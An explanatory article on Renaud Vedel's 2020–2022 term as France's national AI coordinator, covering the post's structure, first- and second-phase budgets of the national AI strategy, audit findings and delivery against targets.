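# Renaud Vedel as France's national AI coordinator, 2020–2022

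## What was the national AI coordinator's job, and who was Renaud Vedel?

Renaud Vedel is a French senior civil servant who served as the country's national coordinator for artificial intelligence from 9 March 2020 until July 2022. The coordinator coordinates work across ministries on the national AI strategy, a programme of public spending and policy measures that President Emmanuel Macron launched in 2018. Vedel was the second person in the post. He had previously worked in the police and the Interior Ministry, and he left to become chief of staff to the minister for digital affairs.

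### Where the strategy came from

In September 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to work out what France should do about AI. He finished in March 2018 (Villani, 2018). On 29 March Macron presented a strategy at the Collège de France in Paris, and the government committed €1.5 billion to it over five years.

Macron announced four priorities: research and higher education in AI, open data, help for the industries that AI would affect most, and ethics. The government later merged two of them, leaving three. By the time Vedel took office, the official priorities were to attract talent and investment to France, spread AI and data science, and settle on an ethical model that balances innovation against fundamental rights.

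### The post before Vedel

Villani's report also recommended a coordinator to work across ministries, since AI fell under no single one. The job went to Bertrand Pailhès, an engineer, who worked from the Prime Minister's digital directorate (the DINSIC, renamed Dinum in October 2019). In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), France's public audit body, the Cour des comptes (Court of Accounts), dates his tenure from February 2018 to November 2019. The starting date looks too early, since there was not yet a strategy to coordinate in February. Télécom Paris, where he had studied, reported the appointment only in September 2018, in *Mounir Mahjoubi nomme Bertrand Pailhès (diplômé Télécom et Mines)* (2018), and credited it to Mounir Mahjoubi, then the junior minister for digital affairs.

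The fullest account of the role before Vedel took over is Pailhès's testimony at a parliamentary hearing on 26 September 2019 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019). He told members that government work on AI fell into five main fields: research, the economy, health, the armed forces and public administration. The ministry responsible for each field had a team of five to ten people to carry out its share of the plan. Pailhès led this network, checked that ministries did what the government had announced, and helped them where a subject needed longer preparation. He also took on what he called "orphan" subjects, especially ethics, which had no ministry of its own.

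Pailhès's main tool was a spreadsheet, which Villani, who took part in the hearing, described as colour-coded and regularly updated, with about sixty rows, one for each action. Pailhès did not want to add a large reporting system to it. Some administrations started AI projects without consulting him, and he cited the customs service's use of data as something he did not follow directly. Once a ministry had launched its actions, he gave it considerable autonomy and mainly checked for actions that contradicted one another. One of his first aims had been to make the policy solid enough to survive changes of fashion and political priority, which meant getting the administration to carry out the plan whatever happened in ministers' private offices.

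### The move to the economy ministry

Pailhès left in November 2019, and the post had no permanent holder for about four months. When the government appointed a successor, it also moved the post from the Prime Minister's services to the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. The Court of Accounts attributes the move to the industrial side of the strategy and the spread of AI through the economy. That fits what Pailhès had told parliament six months earlier. He reported that all the research actions were under way and that the economic side had some targeted programmes, but that the state had "no major instrument" for spreading AI among businesses.

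The move to the DGE brought the coordinator closer to industrial policy, but it also put him inside one of the bodies he had to coordinate, because the DGE already steered the strategy's economic and industrial strand. Dinum had been in a similar position, as it steered the strand on public administration, but it answered to the Prime Minister. Vedel's mandate still came from a Prime Minister's mission letter, although he worked in a directorate of a single ministry.

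### An administrator from the Interior Ministry

Two official biographies, both titled *Renaud Vedel*, describe his career. One is from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international body in which he represented France, and the other is from the OECD. Vedel studied at Sciences Po in Paris, the University of Manchester and the École nationale d'administration, which trains senior civil servants. Since 2012 he has held the rank of prefect, the grade from which the state appoints its representatives in the regions and departments.

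He spent most of his career before AI on policing. He was legal adviser to the director general of the national police from 2005 to 2007. He then spent five years at the Paris police headquarters, where he rose to secretary general for administration and took part in the reform that extended the Paris police prefect's authority to the whole urban area. From 2012 to 2014 he was deputy chief of staff to the Interior Minister, in charge of security policy. After that, he advised the Prime Minister on home affairs, security and intelligence until the end of 2016, and worked on the 2015 Intelligence Act, which set a legal framework for surveillance by the French intelligence services.

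Vedel began working on AI in 2018, when he became the Interior Ministry's coordinator for the subject. He spent about two years dealing with the national strategy from within a ministry before he began coordinating it. Neither biography indicates a background in AI research or in industry. He had long experience of drafting law, running administrations and working between ministries. The government's notice of his appointment, Hôtel de Matignon's *Nomination de M. Renaud Vedel comme Coordinateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2020), introduces him as a senior official with solid experience of the state.

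That notice, which the Prime Minister's office issued on 9 March 2020, defines the mission as "interministerial coordination" of the national strategy. Vedel was to rely on all the administrations concerned and on the research centres and laboratories working on AI. The notice repeats the €1.5 billion figure, but as the strategy's budget. It mentions no funds or staff for the coordinator, and no power to instruct a ministry.

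A more detailed job description appeared only after he had gone, in the advertisement for his successor, which the French AI news site ActuIA summarised in September 2022. It is a fair guide to the post as Vedel left it, since it refers to the 25 measures of the strategy's second phase, announced in November 2021. The coordinator had to:

- draw up the strategy, get his governing committee to approve each action, and oversee the 25 measures from design to completion
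- act as the contact for every part of the state with an interest in AI, including the Court of Accounts and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court
- give advisory opinions on draft rules, among them the European regulation on AI
- represent the French strategy at home and abroad, including in GPAI.

The coordinator's role in funding was to propose commitments jointly with the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement (SGPI), the office under the Prime Minister that manages the state's investment programmes. According to the last page of the Ministère de l'Économie's press kit for the second phase, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), Vedel steered the strategy and the SGPI governed the investment credits that paid for it.

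### How a spending decision was made

For most of the first phase, the coordinator ran the system's central committee, which brought together the SGPI, nine ministries, Dinum, the research institute Inria and the Health Data Hub, the national platform for health data. In October 2021 the government added a smaller strategic committee. It included the SGPI, the ministries most involved, Inria and the two agencies that distribute most of the money: the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), which funds research, and the public investment bank Bpifrance.

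The Court of Accounts sets out the full path of a decision only for the years 2023 to 2025, after Vedel's departure. In that period a project went through these steps:

1. The coordinator chaired monthly meetings of both the steering committee and the strategic committee. The strategic committee prepared the administrations' positions.
2. A ministerial steering committee for digital matters, which also met monthly, examined the project and approved it.
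3. The SGPI signed a formal investment decision.
4. For any sum above €15 million, the executive committee of France 2030 (the state investment plan that pays for the second phase) also had to approve, and then the Prime Minister. This stage took several months.

The first three steps give a reasonable picture of Vedel's last months in office. The Court's auditors write that the committees had changed little since the first phase, and in the 2022 job advertisement the coordinator already reports to the France 2030 digital committee and makes funding proposals with the SGPI. The steps cannot describe his first year and a half, because Macron announced France 2030 only in October 2021 and earlier money came from various ministry budgets and older investment programmes. There is evidence for the €15 million threshold only from 2023 onwards.

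After the signature, the ANR issued the call for projects for the programmes in its charge, set up an international jury, and proposed a list of winners to the Prime Minister. It then signed the contracts, paid out the grants and monitored the work. Bpifrance followed similar steps, but without outside juries. The coordinator could shape what a call was for, but others chose who received the money. In 2019, a member of parliament asked Pailhès whether he helped select the holders of the new research chairs. He answered that his part was very minor, since he had scientific training but no doctorate in AI, and that his job was to carry out the plan.

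### Two people and more than twenty bodies

The coordinator's unit consisted of the coordinator and one deputy, plus interns. Vedel's deputy was Nicolas Amar, who appeared with him at a conference of the French association for artificial intelligence in June 2020 (ActuIA, 2020). If the ministry teams were still the size Pailhès had described, the five main ministries had between 25 and 50 people working on the plan.

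Those ministries were only part of the field. The Court of Accounts counts more than twenty bodies with a direct role in the first phase, and adds that nobody had always defined those roles explicitly. It sorts them by function:

| Function | Main bodies |
|---|---|
| Coordination | National coordinator; SGPI; coordinators of related strategies |
| Steering one strand of the strategy | Inria (research); armed forces ministry (defence and security); Dinum (public administration); DGE (economy and industry); Health Data Hub |
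| Running calls and paying grants | ANR; Bpifrance |
| Following a sector | Economy ministry; higher education and research ministry |
| Carrying out measures | Research organisations CNRS, CEA and Inria; the 3IA institutes, four AI research centres funded by the strategy |

The national coordinator shared the work of coordination with Inria, the national institute for computer science. In June 2019, nine months before Vedel's appointment, the government had put Inria in charge of coordinating research, the largest strand of the strategy, which took nearly half of the money the state committed in the first phase. Inria was also one of the organisations that carried out the research. It was to continue coordinating research on behalf of the research ministry in the second phase, according to the press kit that names Vedel as the strategy's pilot.

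The Court of Accounts also found that, during the first phase, the administration had gradually stopped tracking and consolidating its indicators of progress and had not replaced them with any other measure of performance. That phase covers Pailhès's tenure as well as Vedel's, so the finding is not about Vedel alone. It suggests that the practice of keeping the sixty-row table did not last. A two-person unit had little capacity to maintain such a table for twenty bodies without their help.

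Others thought the post was too weak for its task. At the end of August 2022, a few weeks after Vedel had left, the Conseil d'État (2022) called for a stronger national coordinator and a stronger Etalab, a department of Dinum, so that the state could supply AI services and staff to local authorities. The auditors went further in November 2025, when the coordinator still had essentially one deputy. Their first recommendation was a dedicated general secretariat to steer AI policy across ministries.

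### Departure and a long vacancy

Vedel left the coordinator's job in the government reshuffle that followed the 2022 presidential election. On 4 July, Jean-Noël Barrot announced his appointment as minister delegate for digital transition and telecommunications, a choice that the French Tech Journal's *France's Surprising New Digital Minister* (2022) described as unexpected. Vedel became Barrot's chief of staff on 13 July. He stayed close to AI policy, because Barrot's post came under the economy ministry, where the coordinator also worked.

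The economy ministry then advertised the coordinator's job, as ActuIA reported on 2 September. The post was vacant from 1 October and open to contract staff as well as career officials. The government announced the appointment of Vedel's successor, Guillaume Avrin, on 26 January 2023, six and a half months after Vedel moved to Barrot's office and almost four months after the advertised date. In the meantime, most programmes in the strategy's second phase had yet to start, and France was finishing a term in the presidency of GPAI.

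Avrin had a very different background. According to the Gouvernement français (2023), he was an engineer with a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience, and had led work on testing AI systems at the national metrology laboratory. His formal position was almost the same as Vedel's, with the same mission of coordinating across ministries and the same place in the DGE. However, the 2023 notice adds that he would work "in liaison with" the SGPI, which the 2020 notice had not mentioned, and the head of the SGPI joined two ministers, one of them Barrot, in announcing the appointment.

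## What became of the first phase of the strategy under Vedel?

By the time Vedel took office in March 2020, the government had already made most of the large decisions of the first phase. It had chosen the research institutes, opened a supercomputer and set a budget. From 2020 to 2022, it still had to sign agreements, fill posts, enlarge the supercomputer and spend the money. This went well in research, but much less well in training and in the wider economy.

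### What Vedel inherited

The research minister and the junior minister for digital affairs launched the national AI research programme on 28 November 2018, according to *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, a parliamentary question by Philippe Pradal about the future of the institute in Nice. In April 2019 an international jury selected the four 3IA institutes: PRAIRIE in Paris, MIAI in Grenoble, ANITI in Toulouse and 3IA Côte d'Azur in Nice. The Court of Accounts has reservations about that choice because the jury gave more weight to the proposed projects than to the lasting strengths of the institutions behind them, which may have led it to pass over major universities such as Paris-Saclay.

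The Jean Zay supercomputer opened in 2019 on the Paris-Saclay campus, where the research organisation CNRS runs it for Genci, the national body for high-performance computing. It started with 16 petaflop/s, or 16 million billion calculations per second. This was modest for the time, when the American machines Summit and Sierra had 200 and 125 petaflop/s and Switzerland's Piz Daint had 25. But part of Jean Zay's power was reserved for AI, and researchers doing open research could use it at little or no cost.

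The economic side was less advanced. In July 2018 the government picked two "grand challenges" to fund, one on medical diagnosis and one on making AI systems secure and certifiable. It did not present the rest of its economic plan until July 2019, eight months before Vedel arrived.

### Institutes, chairs and computing power

The 3IA institutes signed their agreements with the state in summer 2020, more than a year after the jury's decision, and effectively started work only in 2021. The auditors considered this delay risky because AI was changing fast enough to make research plans from 2019 obsolete.

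The institutes have 150 research chairs, which are funded positions with resources for a team. Paris has 48 of them, Nice 47, Grenoble 31 and Toulouse 24. Inria estimates that in four years the network brought together more than 500 researchers and over 150 partners, most of them companies, and paid for nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. It also trained more than 13,000 people a year. Inria has an interest in these figures because it coordinated the research strand and initially led the Paris institute. The institutes had less success in creating companies. They proposed six start-ups, and three were founded.

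In 2020 the state added 43 chairs outside the four institutes, and the defence innovation agency shared the cost of four of them. Most of the 43 went to three other centres in the Paris region: DATAIA at Paris-Saclay, SCAI at Sorbonne University, and Hi! PARIS, which the Institut Polytechnique de Paris and the business school HEC run together. This gave Paris-Saclay a share of the programme and so partly made up for the jury's narrow selection.

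Official counts of these results vary. The Court's figures add up to 193 chairs, the Ministère de l'Économie gave 190 in its November 2021 press kit, and Guillaume Avrin, Vedel's successor, gave 180 in a review for ActuIA (2024). The differences are larger for doctorates. The Court counted about 300 doctoral contracts and about 100 company theses. The ministry counted about 370 contracts, including company theses, and in the same sentence gave a total of 500 new doctors.

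The Jean Zay supercomputer was expanded in March 2020, November 2020 and June 2022, reaching 37 petaflop/s by the end of the phase. After each expansion, researchers still asked for more computing time than it could supply. The ministry reported that projects had saturated the machine in less than 18 months and that nearly two new applications were arriving every day. Companies, mainly start-ups, used about 10% of its capacity. In late 2021, its largest project was the development of the language model Bloom.

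The state also paid for a network of engineers, at Jean Zay and in four regional centres, to help academic and industrial users. According to the Court, this combination of computing power and expert support later inspired the European Commission's "AI Factories". Demand exceeded Jean Zay's capacity, which shows that the machine met a real need but, having started well behind its foreign counterparts, stayed too small throughout the phase.

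Recruitment from abroad was weaker, and only 8% of the 3IA chairs were international. The ministry could point to individual successes, such as Joao Marques-Silva, a specialist in automated reasoning who joined the CNRS, and Justine Cassell, a specialist in conversational systems from Carnegie Mellon University whom Inria recruited in 2019. But the auditors concluded that France had fallen short of its ambitions. People in the field blamed uncompetitive salaries and a lack of help with settling in the country.

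The institutes also had little certainty about what would follow and had to wait for a new call for projects. According to the ANR's *France2030 AMI IA Cluster Compte rendu*, the call opened on 15 June 2023, nearly a year after Vedel's departure, with a separate first round for the institutes. All four won funding, AEF info reported. The auditors call the process long and erratic.

### What Vedel wanted to add

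Vedel gave his first public assessment of the strategy on 29 June 2020, less than four months into the job. His deputy, Amar, spoke alongside him, and ActuIA (2020) reported their remarks jointly. They listed the strategy's achievements so far, including the budget, the 3IA institutes, a defence strategy, and the launch of GPAI and of Gaia-X, a European project to make data services work together. "We need to broaden the strategy, to make it a real national strategy," they said, by bringing in local authorities, researchers and people from more sectors.

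Education was the first addition. The Covid-19 lockdown had just pushed schools towards digital tools, and Vedel and Amar thought that education was well behind health, which had extensive medical and administrative data. They wanted software that would adapt the pace of learning to each pupil and recommend the exercises most likely to help. They also tried to reassure teachers that they would stay in charge of the class.

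The second addition was the ecological transition. The environment ministry was setting up an "Ecolab", which was to begin by assembling essential datasets and testing uses of AI in areas such as transport, where it might reduce congestion and unnecessary journeys. The other areas listed were energy, the circular economy and smart cities.

Vedel and Amar expected France to need 7,500 more data scientists within four years, which would bring the number of AI professionals to 21,500. The 7,500 figure probably covers only part of the labour market, because it also appears in the title of a study that the ministry cited in 2021, and that study concerns only engineering and digital consulting firms. The state was going to pay for more than 300 theses, but they also wanted more specialists with three years of higher education, and retraining for engineers who were already strong in mathematics.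 This was a useful correction to a strategy that had concentrated on doctorates and elite researchers.

The first phase did little for most of these additions. The second phase included targets for students below master's level, but the Court found that measures for local areas and the general public were still not a priority by 2025.

Education fared worst. In October 2021 the Prime Minister announced a research programme on digital technology and education, with €77 million planned. It was to support a structured change in how pupils learn with AI and help develop French AI components for schools and universities. The state cancelled it after more than two years of preparation. The Court estimates that the cancellation set the work back by several years. The auditors do not date the decision or name the ministry behind it, and nothing in their account suggests that it was Vedel's. Vedel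 had put education at the top of his list, so the cancellation does show how little a coordinator's support could guarantee, even for a programme the Prime Minister had announced in person.

### Where the money went

The government first programmed €1,527 million for the strategy, the exact amount behind the €1.5 billion in its announcements. The Court compared this plan with the sums that the state later committed, meaning those it had legally promised to recipients. The ministry had published its own table in November 2021. The three sets of figures, in millions of euros of public money, are as follows:

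| Heading | Initially programmed | Government table, November 2021 | Finally committed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Research | 445 | 469 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 334 | 366 |
| Public administration and data | 154 | 204 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 290 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 46 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,527** | **1,342** | **1,272** |

The state committed €255 million, or 17%, less than it had planned. The distribution changed more than the total did. Research gained €143 million, while the economy lost €276 million, or 71% of its allocation. The separate programme for higher education never started. The 3IA institutes did some teaching, but it was not their priority.

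Much of the increase in research seems to come from work with companies. The Carnot institutes and the technological research institutes, two networks that do research for industry, spent about €160 million over the phase, four times the 2018 forecast. If all of this spending was counted as research, it explains about €120 million of the rise. But the total may be less reliable than it looks, because in 2021 the ministry had reached almost the same amount by adding €83 million already spent to €78 million still planned for 2021 and 2022.

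The economic programmes were weak as well as small. The two grand challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and the monitoring of money and results suffered too. The challenge on medical diagnosis funded 17 projects, several of which were still open in June 2025. The second challenge did better, and its main product was Confiance.ai, a set of software tools for trustworthy AI. The state also ran about a dozen "AI Challenges", in which start-ups developed solutions for sponsoring companies and public bodies. The DGE, the directorate where Vedel worked, later found that the sponsors used the technology afterwards in only about one case in ten.

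A call for projects supported 46 uses of AI in public administration, such as reducing errors in traffic fines, removing names from court decisions and detecting fake online reviews. The auditors found these projects interesting but isolated. This call and the Health Data Hub each received about €80 million. Defence received more than a quarter of the committed money, but the armed forces ministry managed this share separately, and in practice it was never part of the common strategy. Vedel was therefore coordinating a programme worth closer to €900 million than €1.3 billion.

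### Why the figures disagree

The government's table and the Court's differ by only €70 million in total, but by €176 million on the economy and €119 million on research. The auditors attribute the largest gaps to general funding programmes. The first phase had almost no money of its own. To start it quickly, the government drew on existing budgets, including funds for innovation, skills and the reform of public services. When one of those funds supported a project that used AI, somebody had to decide how much of the grant to count as part of the AI strategy.

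A slightly broader or narrower definition of an AI project can change the total under the economic heading by hundreds of millions of euros. The ministry calculated that national and regional innovation aid for AI projects rose from €170 million in 2018 to €1,180 million in 2021. The 2021 figure alone is almost as large as the Court's total for the whole first phase.

The ministry published its table more than a year before the phase ended and did not specify whether the sums were programmed, committed or paid. The €46 million for higher education may therefore have been money the government still intended to spend.

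Private funding makes the totals even harder to compare. The ministry's total of €1,646 million included €304 million of it, and Avrin later gave a figure of €1.85 billion for the same phase. The Court could not establish a reliable figure for private funding and found that earlier announcements were not based on a rigorous method. There is also no reliable total for what the state paid out. The Court reconstructed its own table from data supplied by the SGPI and the coordinator, and warns that the commitments are approximate. Its figures are the best available, but only the large movements between headings are reliable.

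### The auditors' verdict

The Court has examined the first phase twice. Its April 2023 report covered research and higher education, the main areas of spending, according to SCAI's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023). The second inquiry covered the whole strategy. The auditors notified the administrations on 21 February 2025 and worked from March to May, examining about twenty bodies through documents and visits and interviewing about fifty people. They sent their provisional findings to the bodies concerned for written replies, held hearings in September and published the report in November.

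This procedure let officials correct errors, but it could not recover information that nobody had collected. The Court also notes that no one has evaluated the defence, public administration and economic strands as thoroughly as it evaluated research in 2023, so its judgement is firmest on research, the strand that went best.

The 2023 evaluation concluded that prioritising research had kept France from falling behind, and that the strategy had begun to organise a field that French institutions had not previously treated as a discipline in its own right. It also found that the research centres needed to work together more closely and that their funding was too short-term.

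In their 2025 report, the auditors credit the successive coordinators, along with Bpifrance and Inria, with an essential role in building a French AI community of researchers, companies and investors. They do not single out Vedel, and this is the closest they come to praising him. They base their judgment on the opinion of many people in the field, which is reasonable evidence given how hard a network is to measure. But they also say the community grew markedly faster in the second phase, most of which took place under Avrin.

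The criticism concerns steering, particularly the abandoned indicators. The 2025 report repeats this finding from 2023 but gives no year for the decline. It describes steering as weakening "over time" and the indicators as disappearing "gradually". The decline fairly clearly happened between September 2019, when Pailhès was still updating his table of actions, and April 2023, when the auditors published their finding. Vedel held the post for 28 of the roughly 42 months in between, so some of the decline very probably happened during his tenure. It could also have begun before his appointment or worsened after he left. The ministry could still count chairs, theses and computing projects in November 2021, so some monitoring had survived, but these counts measure activity and are little help in judging whether the strategy was working.

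The Court had recommended that the government agree on shared objectives and a few priority indicators. The government did so only in 2024, with four indicators covering training, innovation, France's attractiveness and the spread of AI. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* now lists performance indicators and outside evaluations among the tools France uses to monitor its strategy. Of the seven recommendations from 2023, the auditors considered four fully carried out and two partly. The government had not acted on the remaining recommendation, to estimate how many schoolteachers, lecturers and researchers trained in the use of AI the country would need and to plan their training.

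## What did the November 2021 plan promise, and what was delivered?

On 8 November 2021 the research minister, Frédérique Vidal, and the junior minister for digital affairs, Cédric O, presented the second phase of the strategy, which was to run until 2025. Drawing up the strategy was part of the coordinator's job, so Vedel very probably helped prepare the plan, but the documents from that day do not show which parts were his. The press kit from the Ministère de l'Économie opens with an editorial by the two ministers and Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, and names Vedel only on its last page. The French government's press release, *Nouvelle phase de la stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle* (2021), does not mention him.

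The plan aimed to train and recruit more people with AI skills, make France a leader in embedded and trustworthy AI, and get more businesses to use AI. Embedded AI runs inside a device such as a car or a robot instead of in a remote data centre. Trustworthy AI is AI whose reliability engineers can test and certify. To these two the ministry often added frugal AI, which needs little data, computing power or energy.

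The government launched the second phase without evaluating the first, as the Court of Accounts points out, and simply called the first phase a success in the press kit. Even so, the plan addressed gaps in the first phase. Half of its public money was for training, where the first phase had done very little, and most of the rest was for industry, where the first phase had fallen furthest short of its budget.

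### The bet on embedded AI

The ministry argued that the time was right to invest in embedded AI. It said the first wave of AI had mainly served consumers, in uses where errors did little harm, and that a second wave would reach factories, vehicles and public infrastructure as connected devices and 5G networks spread. The press kit cites a European Commission estimate that about 80% of data was processed in central cloud services and 20% close to where it was produced, and that these shares could be reversed within five years. It also cites market forecasts that sales of chips for embedded AI could triple by 2025, to more than $50 billion.

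The ministry believed that even the largest digital companies had not yet captured this market. France also had likely customers in its car, defence, energy and telecoms industries, and strong research in electronics. The field was a sensible choice, and the auditors still see a possible French advantage over the United States and China in embedded AI for transport.

The target for France to win 10–15% of the world market for embedded AI by 2025 was much less sensible. The ministry did not define that market, but if it meant the chips in its own forecast, the target implied annual sales of at least $5 billion to $7.5 billion within four years. To reach it, the state offered €265 million and expected €310 million from private partners and €60 million from Europe.

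### A budget with several totals

The ministry announced €2.22 billion over five years. The public share was to come from three places: the fourth Programme d'investissements d'avenir (PIA4), an existing state investment programme; France 2030, which was then only a month old and later absorbed PIA4; and other public budgets. The headline figure does not match the table in the same press kit, as these sums in millions of euros show:

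| Calculation | Result |
|---|---:|
| PIA4 (557) + other public money (288) + France 2030 (700) | 1,545 |
| Adding private money (506) and European funds (86), as in the table | 2,137 |
| Adding the European funds (86) a second time | 2,223 |

The last line is an inference, since the ministry did not explain its total, but it fits well because €2,223 million rounds to the headline figure. Another possible explanation uses the PIA4 contribution of €648 million listed elsewhere in the press kit. That gives a total of €2,228 million, which fits slightly less well.

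Even the table may count some money twice, because the ministry included European funds in the €288 million of other public money and then listed them separately. Without the separate entry, the total is €2,051 million. The government's press release gave the total as €2 billion, which is the safest of the published figures.

Other figures in the plan's documents are also inconsistent. The number of smaller companies to be helped was 400 on one page and 500 on another. Public money for trustworthy AI was €111 million in the table and €80 million in the text. The number of new start-ups was to triple by the end of 2023 according to the press kit, but by 2025 according to the press release.

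### What the state spent

The second phase was smaller and slower than announced. The table compares the public money announced in 2021 with the Court of Accounts' figures for France 2030, in millions of euros. Commitments and payments are up to 30 June 2025.

| Strand | Announced | Programmed | Committed | Paid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training and research | 910 | 688 | 525 | 136 |
| Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | 376 | 221 | 185 | 95 |
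| Adoption by business | 259 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generative AI and computing power | 0 | 136 | 109 | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,545** | **1,055** | **830** | **289** |

The auditors' description of the final programme as a third smaller than the one announced probably overstates the cut. The final €1,055 million is France 2030 money only, while the announced €1,545 million included €288 million from other public budgets. If both totals include only PIA4 and France 2030 money, the reduction is between 16% and 22%, depending on which PIA4 figure is right.

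Official statements also give larger sums. The French government's press release *France 2030* (2024) put the money for AI at nearly €2.5 billion, and the auditors report an estimate of €3.4 billion committed by the end of 2024. The €3.4 billion covers AI across all of France 2030, including programmes outside the AI strategy.

Having France 2030 as the only funder made the money easier to follow than in the first phase, but it also restricted what the strategy could pay for. France 2030 mainly supports companies and laboratories that supply technology. Modernising public administration falls outside its remit, so that part of the first phase received nothing from the strategy after 2023.

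Support for businesses that wanted to use AI was an exception to France 2030's usual approach, and its funding fell far below the amount announced. The fall is smaller than the table shows because some schemes moved to other headings. Adding back software libraries, start-up support, frugal AI projects and European test facilities brings the total to about €76 million, still less than a third of the €259 million announced.

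IA Booster, run by Bpifrance, was the only scheme that directly helped companies adopt AI. The government cut its budget from €25 million to €10 million in 2023 because it expected investment in AI start-ups to have a wider effect. Even the original €25 million was less than 2% of the plan's public money, although adoption was one of the plan's three aims.

### The AI Clusters

The largest scheme, AI Clusters, pays for university centres that combine research and teaching. It began as a promise in the 2021 plan to spend €500 million on a few world-class training centres. According to the ANR's *IA Cluster*, the state later cut the budget from €500 million to €360 million and shortened the projects from seven years to five. The Court puts the earlier budget at €450 million.

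An international committee of 16, chaired by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes of the company Helsing, examined twelve full applications and rejected three. In March 2024, the state asked the remaining applicants for more information because of the smaller budget. Macron announced the nine winners on 21 May, and the Prime Minister signed the decision on 4 November. The grants range from €20 million to €75 million. Seven of the nine centres had already received money in the first phase, either as 3IA institutes or through individual research chairs.

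Three years passed between the plan and the first commitment of funds. The Court writes that applicants had waited two years since submitting their bids, but according to the ANR's calendar, they submitted full applications between September and November 2023, about a year before the signature. Most of the delay came before then, as the government took 19 months to open the call. Vedel was in office for the first eight of those months.

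The clusters aim to train 101,600 people in 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. Most attracted far more private funding than the required 20%. However, the grants mainly pay for temporary staff, which is a poor basis for permanent degree courses.

### Delays before and after Vedel's departure

Other programmes also started slowly, although some preparation was quick. For the €73 million research programme, the research organisations CEA, CNRS and Inria consulted the field, received 252 replies and drew nine projects from them, according to *PEPR IA*, an account by LISN, a computer science laboratory at Paris-Saclay. The three organisations sent the projects to the ANR in mid-March 2022, and a committee of experts approved them early that summer. The contracts were not ready until autumn 2023.

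LISN dates the mission letter that started this work to 14 December 2022, which must be an error for 2021. The CNRS slides *Plan IA* give 14 February 2022 as the deadline for the programme file, two months after the corrected date.

The call for embedded AI projects opened on the day of the announcement, but the first money came only in May 2023 (the Court's table has "2003", an obvious misprint). Of the schemes for which the auditors give starting dates, only Compétences et métiers d'avenir, a general training programme with €200 million for AI, had committed any money by the time Vedel left. It made its first commitments in June 2022.

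The slow start began under Vedel, but he left only eight months after the announcement. The auditors blame France 2030's complicated procedures and the habit of saving decisions for annual events such as the VivaTech trade fair. Both problems continued long after he left. The main cuts also came later, when the government moved money within France 2030 and needed funds for generative AI.

### Which targets France met

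The ministry had set targets for 2025, some with earlier deadlines. By the end of 2025 the evidence on the main ones was as follows:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Help 400 smaller companies adopt AI | Met, if a diagnosis counts as help |
| Support 10 frugal AI projects | Probably met, with about a dozen local authorities involved |
| Join several European AI test facilities | Met, with French success in all five calls |
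| Launch four industrial demonstrators by the end of 2022 | Very probably missed |
| Recruit 15 leading foreign scientists by January 2024 | Very probably missed |
| Triple the number of start-ups created from research | No comparable figure |
| Train 2,000 undergraduates and 1,500 master's students, with 200 extra theses a year | No comparable figure |
| Win 10–15% of the embedded AI market | No figure, and unlikely |

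About 700 companies began an IA Booster diagnosis, which identifies ways for a business to use AI. Only about 120 then paid for help choosing a solution and planning its introduction. Bpifrance had intended to offer a further stage, in which companies would try out the solution, but there was no money for it. The national coordinator's office itself considers the results mixed. The scheme reached the numerical target, but there is little sign that it changed how French businesses work.

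The industrial demonstrators were meant for cars, aircraft, factories and energy. The state committed no money under the embedded AI call until five months after the deadline, so it could hardly have launched them on time with those funds.

The research programme was to recruit foreign scientists through special chairs, but LISN reports that the first call was still in preparation after the projects had signed their contracts in autumn 2023. That left no realistic chance of filling 15 posts by January 2024. The CNRS's *Choose France* (2023) describes a separate scheme that offered up to two posts that year to researchers between two and seven years past their doctorates. The CNRS says the 2026 edition again has two.

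France had 502 AI start-ups in 2021 and more than 1,000 in 2025, but the target was for new companies that came out of research, which the available figures don't count separately. Progress on training is even harder to judge, because the AI Clusters received their first commitments only in November 2024, too late to have much effect on student numbers by 2025.

The Court of Accounts calls the situation in embedded AI "fragile". Some French hardware companies are among the best placed in Europe, but they struggle to stand out against foreign competitors and to raise money. Large companies are quickly finding uses for embedded AI, which supports the ministry's forecast of demand but does not mean that French suppliers are winning the sales.

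### The missed turn to generative AI

The 2021 plan contained no budget for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Its research priorities were embedded, frugal, decentralised and trustworthy AI, and the mathematics behind AI. The auditors conclude that, just before ChatGPT's release, the government had not anticipated the importance of generative AI.

Yet the ministry knew that large language models were advancing. Its press kit lists progress in language processing among the main changes since 2018. It also describes BigScience, the largest project then running on the Jean Zay supercomputer, in which a consortium led by the Franco-American start-up Hugging Face was building a giant multilingual model to rival the best available. French was to be one of the model's eight main languages. BigScience released the model, BLOOM, in July 2022, the month Vedel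 left.

The ministry presented BigScience as proof of Jean Zay's value and as a way to strengthen the place of French in language technology. It did not ask whether French companies would need support to build their own language models.

The planners could not have been expected to predict ChatGPT. Few people foresaw such a product, and the researchers whom the state consulted did not put generative AI among the priorities either. LISN describes the field as "still confidential" when the research programme began, in the French sense of being known to few people. But a language model was already the biggest user of the state's own AI supercomputer, which gave the planners good reason to set aside some money for large language models. The amount need not have been large. The generative AI strand that the government added later accounts for €136 million, less than a tenth of the public money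 announced in 2021.

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, when the coordinator's post was vacant. The vacancy probably did France little harm in this area, since Avrin became coordinator two months later and made generative AI his priority for the first half of 2023. The lack of French companies was a bigger problem. Avrin recalled in ActuIA that France then had only one company, LightOn, working on generative foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. LightOn had taken part in BigScience, so the Jean Zay supercomputer had probably helped to preserve some of the expertise France now needed.

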